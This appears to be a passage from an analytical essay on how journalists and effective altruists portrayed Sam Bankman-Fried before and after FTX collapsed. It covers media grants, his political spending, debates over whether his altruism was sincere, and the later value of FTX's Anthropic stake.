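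Morrison also appears in the Sequoia profile. Fisher met him in Nassau at a weekly party for people who hoped the FTX Foundation would fund their projects. There, Morrison cheerfully explained that the foundation wanted to distribute a lot of money quickly, and that one way was to give it to someone in the movement. His doubts do not appear in Fisher's account.

The most direct criticism of Bankman-Fried came from Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had written a paper with Luke Kemp against what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. Cremer thought funders were capturing the movement's priorities. She complained that everyone was now in the Bahamas and had to listen to three-hour podcasts with Bankman-Fried "because he's the one with all the money". She said people assumed that someone good at crypto must be good at public policy too.

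Kemp told Ackermann much the same thing that October, saying that a few funders with a particular ideology select the ideas they like, perhaps unconsciously, and that researchers have to speak their language to get ahead. Kemp and Cremer were co-authors, so his account is not fully independent of Cremer's. A pseudonymous critic, Sven Rone, had also warned in September that relying on very rich donors created conflicts of interest, and that attacks on FTX could damage the movement's reputation. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, calls this warning prescient.

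Bankman-Fried's money cannot have caused the movement's turn to AI, because the interest came first. Gleiberman, who collected more than 12,000 documents from the movement and its members, argues that journalists mistook an old concern for a new one. In 2012 MacAskill was already writing that recruits often arrived worried about poverty or animals and later came to care about existential risk. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, when Bankman-Fried was still a salaried trader, and 80,000 Hours has ranked AI and other existential risks at the top of its list since that year. Gleiberman thinks the movement presented itself to the public as focused on poverty and presented itself differently to committed members. That seems a little strong, since she found her evidence on public websites, but it does explain why the change looked so sudden from outside. Cremer's charge still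 holds in a narrower form, that new money made an existing preference harder to challenge.

Lewis-Kraus was suspicious of how the movement talked to outsiders. Some dissidents told him that its leaders would say anything in public if it helped the cause. He thought this was partly paranoia, but he did find a core group that managed the movement's messages. The group discussed how to say that climate change probably mattered less than runaway AI without sounding like denialists. He also found it convenient that philosophers and computer scientists had concluded that people in their own fields were the ones to save the world.

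He wrote that the members could look like "a chipper doomsday cult" to outsiders, but felt that they were just deciding how to share out limited resources. He added that most charities and governments do this with "perhaps one thought too few". The phrase reverses the philosopher Bernard Williams's famous line that a man who looks for a moral justification before saving his wife instead of a stranger has had one thought too many.

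### How readers took it

Most effective altruists who discussed the profile on the movement's online forum liked it. One called it neither worshipful nor a hit piece. Several said it captured the tensions in the movement, and some preferred Vox's article or Time's. One reader pointed out that three hours is a normal length for an 80,000 Hours interview, and that it made sense to question a major new funder about his priorities. This is fair, but it partly supports Cremer's point, since people wanted to hear his views on policy largely because he was paying.

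The complaints about AI were sharper. Lewis-Kraus had written that he could see how comforting it might be to think about the end of the world. Two readers thought he had this backwards. One of them had suffered from the worry and knew of others who had left the movement because of it. He also disliked the comparison with science fiction, which he thought Lewis-Kraus had supported with hand-picked examples. Another reviewer found AI risk "oddly underemphasised". He seems to have meant this partly as praise, since he listed it with the unfair attacks that Lewis-Kraus had avoided. He was more critical of the remark on philosophers and computer scientists, because he thought people who warn about a field get called cranks if they work outside it and self-important if they work in it.

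Outsiders read the same profile quite differently. The blog post *Effective Altruism* (2022), written in August, three months before FTX failed, praised the profile highly and quoted long passages, but concluded that the movement felt like "highly sophisticated fund raising" and might be "just another grift". The philosopher Crary (2023) later counted the profile as part of a "blitz of largely positive media attention" for MacAskill's book. The profile was friendly to MacAskill, but it gave readers who finished it plenty of reasons to worry about where the money was leading his movement.

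### Two views of the money in politics

Matthews and Ackermann covered many of the same topics from opposing positions. Matthews had pledged a tenth of his income to effective charities, and admitted that he found it hard to write dispassionately about a movement that had changed his life. Years earlier, he had felt ashamed of asking a conference to pay for his flight, because the money could have bought bed nets. By 2021, however, Bankman-Fried's foundation was offering people travel to the Bahamas, up to six months' housing and $10,000 each. Despite his attachment to the movement, Matthews feared that it could "come crashing down" if it depended on a few huge donors. He was thinking of falling markets and bad management, and did not raise the possibility of fraud.

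Ackermann objected to who was deciding, calling effective altruism a conservative project that left big choices to a small group of technocrats, most of them white and male. For criticism of the AI spending, she relied mainly on Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute. Gebru found it "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence, and objected to putting billions into it "while people are starving". The second objection has force, given how many lives the same money could save for certain. But neither Gebru nor Ackermann argued that the danger was unreal, and Ackermann's phrase about menaces "ripped from the pages of science fiction" does not show that it was. Matthews had given up the science fiction objection years before. Ackermann also reported that the Future Fund was offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives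 on AI, which counts against the charge of a closed circle.

Matthews and Ackermann both used Carrick Flynn's campaign to show what happened when this money entered politics. Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and co-founded a centre there on AI governance, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. A political committee funded mainly by Bankman-Fried spent $10 million on him by Matthews's count and $11 million by Ackermann's. He lost to Andrea Salinas, an experienced state politician.

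Matthews thought the plan made sense from within the movement. A charity can buy bed nets without anyone's permission, but preventing a catastrophe from AI or a pandemic takes laws, and no member of Congress was devoted to either problem. But the plan looked bad. Bankman-Fried was lobbying Congress on crypto rules at the time, and a local newspaper presented the campaign as a crypto baron's attempt to buy a seat. Matthews called this an "optical blunder", which is rather mild, because voters couldn't tell whether Bankman-Fried wanted an ally on pandemic policy or one for FTX, and he could easily have wanted both.

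Ackermann started with how Flynn looked to voters. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, few people in the district had heard of him, and one resident called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". She summarised his platform as economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters, without mentioning AI, the subject he had specialised in. She also read a long analysis of the defeat by Daniel Eth, a researcher at Flynn's old institute, who was surprised that voters had not warmed to someone so "unusually selfless and intelligent". Eth recommended that future candidates vote more often and spend more time in the district.

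## How the coverage was reread after FTX failed

Sequoia Capital told its investors on 9 November 2022 that its stake in FTX was worthless. It removed Fisher's profile the next morning, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Sequoia later posted an editor's note that gives these dates but does not evaluate the article. As Romer pointed out, anyone can still read the piece in the Internet Archive.

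80,000 Hours kept its interview online and, on 17 November, put a disavowal above the transcript. The charity admitted that it had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of someone pursuing a high-impact career, and added, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Keeping the transcript was more useful than deleting it, because readers can see what went wrong. In the episode, which came out seven months before FTX failed, Wiblin introduced his guest as a vegan who slept on a beanbag and lived with roommates. When Wiblin asked why sceptics should believe the money would go to charity, Bankman-Fried suggested they "check in again in a year". He also put the chance that he would give less than $1 billion at under 10%, since "something real bad would have to happen".

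### Charmed reporters

The most specific evidence that Bankman-Fried charmed the press comes from Semafor, where Reed Albergotti compared his coverage with that of Brian Armstrong, head of the American exchange Coinbase. On the same day in August 2022, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times published nearly identical articles that blamed Armstrong for Coinbase's falling share price and compared him unfavourably with Bankman-Fried. The Times took Coinbase's revenue from audited accounts, but for FTX it used a rough figure Bankman-Fried had emailed. The Journal noted that FTX had only 300 employees, which Albergotti thinks should have looked like a warning.

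Albergotti attributed the difference to manners and politics. Armstrong snubbed reporters, and in 2020 he told his staff not to discuss politics at work. Bankman-Fried answered the phone, leaked stories and gave millions to Democrats. He later admitted that he hid his donations to Republicans because he knew reporters would dislike them.

The emailed figure is the strongest part of this case because it concerns how reporters checked a fact, not just how warmly they wrote. But private companies always have this advantage over listed ones, however charming their founders are. Nathaniel Popper, who used to cover crypto for the Times, also told Albergotti that Coinbase employees had come to him with accounts of discrimination after he wrote about Armstrong's memo, so at least some of Armstrong's bad press was ordinary reporting.

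Ashley Rindsberg was angrier in the magazine Tablet. He mocked the Times for saying Bankman-Fried lived modestly when he had a $40 million penthouse, and claimed a myth this large had to come from "sustained, coordinated effort". He showed that Bankman-Fried was good at publicity, but not that anybody coordinated the coverage. He also credited the Forbes line about a "mercenary" to Fortune and treated it as flattery, though it was one of the harshest things anyone printed at the time.

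Paul (2022), in *While Crypto Bro Scammed Clients, Reporters Scammed Readers*, written for the media watchdog FAIR, made a similar mistake with Faux. He quoted Faux's "Robin Hood" comparison but left out Faux's question about whether money would corrupt Bankman-Fried. Paul is more convincing when he complains that none of the articles he lists really investigated whether the business could last. The financial journalist Doug Henwood told him that business reporters fear losing access to their sources, and that while markets are rising nobody wants to be "the skunk at the picnic".

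Both critics also attacked the Times for its first long article on the collapse. Rindsberg cited a tally showing that the article ran to more than 2,000 words without using terms such as "fraud" and "theft". Prosecutors had not yet charged anyone, so some caution was reasonable. It is harder to defend repeating Bankman-Fried's own description of the missing money as a large "margin position".

### Money for newsrooms

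Rindsberg suspected that money had helped, and Bankman-Fried did put a lot of money into journalism. The largest known sum was $43 million that Alameda secretly lent to Michael McCaffrey, chief executive of the crypto news site The Block, according to CoinDesk (2022). McCaffrey resigned when the loans came to light, and The Block said nobody else there had known about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that Alameda had also put $3.56 million into BlockBeats and $5 million into Odaily, two smaller crypto news sites.

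General newsrooms were mostly more open about their financial ties to Bankman-Fried. ProPublica (2022) had announced its grant in a press release that February, Semafor disclosed his investment in its article on Armstrong, and Vox disclosed its grant when it covered the collapse. But on 11 November The Intercept described his spending on Flynn's campaign in Oregon without mentioning that his foundation was paying for some of The Intercept's reporting. It told Defector that this was a mistake (*Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed*), and added notes to its articles about him. Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022) gives the sums for Vox and The Intercept, and Reuters relayed the figure for Semafor.

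| Recipient | Promised or invested | Paid before the collapse | What the recipient did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Block's chief executive | $43 million in loans | $43 million | The Block had no plan in December 2022 to return it |
| Semafor | About $10 million | About $10 million | Planned in January 2023 to buy him out |
| ProPublica | $5 million | $1.6 million | Agreed in November 2023 to return it |
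| The Intercept | $4 million | $500,000 | Undecided in December 2022 |
| Law and Justice Journalism Project | About $630,000 | About $630,000 | Looked for other funders |
| Vox's Future Perfect | $200,000 | $200,000, of which it spent $14,000 | Planned to hand over the rest |

Bankman-Fried denied trying to buy influence, according to Fox News' *FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried denies he was trying to buy influence*. Defector, which called him a thief, also rejected the idea that he had bought loyalty. It complained instead that journalism has come to depend on rich patrons.

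The list of recipients mostly supports this. Fortune, Forbes, Bloomberg, the Times, The New Yorker and Time, which published most of the main articles, are not on it. Vox is, but it first wrote about him 17 months before the grant. Matthews's long article on the movement appeared in the same month as the grant, but he used it to warn about relying on a few huge donors. The Block is a worrying exception, because its chief executive had received $43 million from Alameda and so had a reason to go easy on it, whatever his reporters knew.

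### Blaming the philosophy

Alice Crary had been attacking effective altruism since 2021, before FTX failed. She thinks that ranking good deeds by an abstract calculation hides the political and economic arrangements that make some people poor and others rich enough to be donors. On this view, Bankman-Fried was hardly an impostor, and effective altruists should expect donors like him because they ask how to spend a fortune well but seldom ask how it was made. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, argued in Wired in 2024 that effective altruists count the good their money does while neglecting the harm, and rely on probability estimates for which nobody can hold them accountable.

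The 80,000 Hours interview contains some of the best evidence for this view. Wiblin, not Bankman-Fried, brought up staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. He said this would be madness for an individual, but "from an altruistic point of view, it's not so crazy". Bankman-Fried replied, "Completely agree." Wiblin was imagining a donor betting their own money, and he said only that altruists should be much more open to such gambles. But like Fisher later, he did not mention the exchange's customers at this point.

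Matthews replied in Vox in December 2022. He accepted that philosophical errors had contributed to the disaster, but argued that the movement's causes were still worthwhile despite the donor's downfall. He was clearly right about the causes, since a bed net works just as well whoever paid for it, and the danger from pandemics or AI did not shrink when FTX went bankrupt. Defector dismissed the article as "an arrogant defense" of effective altruism, and Matthews disclosed that he worked for the section of Vox that had received the grant. His reply is weaker against Crary and Wenar, who attacked the way effective altruists choose causes and donors as well as the causes themselves. Still, the philosophy cannot be the whole explanation for the disaster, because thousands of people accept much the same ideas and have never stolen from anyone.

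### What the movement's leaders knew

Lewis-Kraus returned to the subject in The New Yorker in December 2022, arguing that the leaders of effective altruism had passed on a flattering picture of Bankman-Fried's frugality and discounted warnings about his conduct. He had obtained messages from a private Slack channel where senior figures discussed, among other things, threats to the movement's reputation.

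In July 2022 one member of the channel reported a conversation with a government official in Washington. The official had been investigating someone for a crime and was surprised to find that this person seemed to help run effective altruism. The member made clear that the person was Bankman-Fried, and added that in some circles he was known for regularly breaking laws to make money. But the member presented this mainly as a public-relations risk.

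A month later, Wiblin used the same channel to complain about Lewis-Kraus's profile of MacAskill. He thought magazine writers cared about personal quirks rather than whether ideas were true, whereas for effective altruists "our great virtue is being right". Lewis-Kraus took this as a sign of the underlying problem, which was that leaders would overlook a donor's behaviour if they liked his ideas and his money. By early that summer, the Future Fund had promised more than $28 million to the movement's main institutions.

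MacAskill insisted to Lewis-Kraus that the movement's leaders had always stressed acting with integrity. He also said publicly that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, as Fortune (2022) reported three days after the bankruptcy. Others defended the leaders by noting that the warnings were vague. The July message did not specify the crime or name a victim, and its author admitted having no data on how much worse things might get. Anyone as rich and prominent as Bankman-Fried attracts rumours. People may also have repeated the Corolla story in good faith, because a billionaire's cheap car is easier to remember than his expensive flat.

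This defence looked weaker after Time reported in March 2023 that people had repeatedly warned leaders of the movement, beginning in 2018, that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent in running Alameda. *Complete Scam* (2023), a post on the blog Eschaton, quoted the report at length and accused a New Yorker profile of going along with an "obvious grift". The 2018 warnings cannot have been about stealing from FTX's customers, since FTX did not exist yet. But taking his former colleagues seriously would have been enough for leaders to decide against making him the movement's best-known success, even if they did not foresee a fraud.

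Lewis-Kraus concluded that the leaders had behaved "more or less normally", much like the venture capitalists, and did not call them unusually negligent. The trouble, he thought, was that they saw themselves as exceptional.

### An ordinary failure

Sequoia had professional analysts and a great deal of its clients' money at stake, but it judged Bankman-Fried no better than the magazines did. If Sequoia could not see through him, a reporter with a week in the Bahamas had little chance of doing so. In its letter of 9 November, quoted in The Block's *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless*, Sequoia claimed "a rigorous diligence process". Less than two weeks later, according to The Block's *Sequoia Capital apologizes to investors after $150 million FTX loss* (2022), its partners apologised for losing $150 million, promised to check future investments more carefully and said they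 believed Bankman-Fried had misled them.

Richard Tofel, a veteran media executive, made the same defence of the newsrooms that took grants. In a Washington Post story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, he said no one had seemed to doubt that Bankman-Fried was enormously rich. Chris Roush, a journalism dean, disagreed. He thought the newsrooms should have looked harder before taking the money because crypto was so volatile and opaque.

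At least one charity with far fewer resources than Sequoia looked harder. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, applied to the Future Fund and received an offer, but its trustees turned the money down after due diligence. Its founder, Max Roser, told Fortune this without saying why they declined. The trustees may have suspected FTX in particular or just disliked crypto.

Rindsberg drew a harsher comparison with the journalists who brought FTX down. On 2 November CoinDesk revealed how closely FTX and Alameda were tied, and the newsletter Dirty Bubble Media then questioned whether FTX was solvent. Rindsberg thinks these small outlets shamed the large ones. He leaves out that CoinDesk had seen a private Alameda balance sheet, which the profile writers did not have.

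The excuse that everyone was fooled is also weaker than it seems, because the people who trusted Bankman-Fried relied on each other's confidence instead of judging him independently. Sequoia's investment made FTX look sound to reporters, whose articles made it look sound to customers and charities.

### Was he sincere?

How much blame the philosophy deserves depends partly on whether Bankman-Fried believed in it. If the altruism was an act, he deceived reporters and effective altruists, and utilitarianism is hard to blame. If he meant it, his beliefs may have helped him justify the fraud to himself.

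The best-known evidence that Bankman-Fried was faking his ethics comes from messages he exchanged with Kelsey Piper of Vox days after the bankruptcy. When she asked whether the ethics had been mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it had been, and mocked the game of saying the right things so that people would like you. Defector called his admissions a "mask-off moment" for the whole movement. But he had also told Piper that not all of it was a front, and he later said he had been talking about companies' gestures to look good, not about his giving. The messages support either account, and he was probably under great strain when he wrote them.

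Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, gave more useful evidence at his trial in October 2023. She testified that he was a utilitarian who thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that philosophy. She also said he had given up a luxury company car for the Corolla because it was better for his image. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had reason to help the prosecution, but she seems unlikely to have invented the detail about the car. Her two statements are compatible, because someone who thinks only results matter can stage his own modesty to raise more money for causes he really cares about.

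Michael Lewis, who spent many months with Bankman-Fried for his book *Going Infinite* (2023), found people who thought his indifference to luxury was real. A former Jane Street employee told Lewis that leaving the firm was easy for Bankman-Fried "because he didn't have a lifestyle", a remark Prospect quoted in its review. Bankman-Fried had told Wiblin that he wasn't much of a consumer, though he did "kind of like nice apartments". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023) called the book's glimpses of his philanthropy unflattering.

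Bankman-Fried has not abandoned altruism in prison. In November 2026 he told Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster, that if not for the fraud, the good the Future Fund did would have made FTX worth it. Dellinger (2026) replied in *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* that the fraud had hurt the causes he wanted to help, because it left them depending on stolen money.

Bankman-Fried was probably both sincere about wanting to do good, as his early donations at Jane Street suggest, and calculating about how he appeared. If he was sincere, the philosophical critics are more persuasive, though someone who wants to win can also use a sincere belief as an excuse.

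### The Anthropic stake

His largest bet on AI now looks like a brilliant investment. In late 2021, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not released its Claude models, Alameda paid $500 million for roughly 13.5% of the company. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The Most Regrettable Investment in History"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the holding at about 44.5 million shares. The stake shrank to 7.84% by 2024 as Anthropic raised money from other investors, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion*.

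FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares that year in two batches for about $1.34 billion, at a profit of more than $800 million for FTX's creditors. In *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, Grigera Naón (2026) says the buyers included Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund. She attributes the entire $1.34 billion purchase to Jane Street, which cannot be right if the others also bought shares.

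Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 put FTX's old stake in the company back in the news. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) multiplied the holding by the first day's closing price of $97.17 to get $43.28 billion, 32 times what the administrators got for it. That figure is right only if each of the original 44.5 million shares has since become ten; otherwise the holding would be worth $4.3 billion. Grigera Naón's estimate of $35 billion, from just before the flotation, fits the same assumption. EconoTimes's figure of $117.6 billion is much too high, because it applies the 2024 percentage to a later valuation and ignores the shares Anthropic has issued since.

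Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale. At $43 billion, the stake alone would be worth more than his whole fortune at its peak and would cover the customers' $8 billion loss five times over. But customers wanted their cash in November 2022, and FTX could not have paid them that week with shares in a young private company. The administrators' job was to repay people, not to speculate with their money for another two years. And as the appeals court said, he defrauded customers when he moved their money, however well he invested it.

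The Anthropic stake looks worse as philanthropy than it did in Fisher's profile, which listed Anthropic among the causes Bankman-Fried was backing. The profit went to FTX's creditors, not to charity. Some of the later gain may reach good causes through the Ford Foundation, though not ones Bankman-Fried chose.

The share price also doesn't show whether Bankman-Fried's money made AI safer, because Anthropic's shares could have risen just as much if his $500 million mainly sped up a dangerous race. He told Goldfine that the leading AI companies would probably be worth trillions, and put the chance that AI destroys humanity "somewhere in the 25% range".
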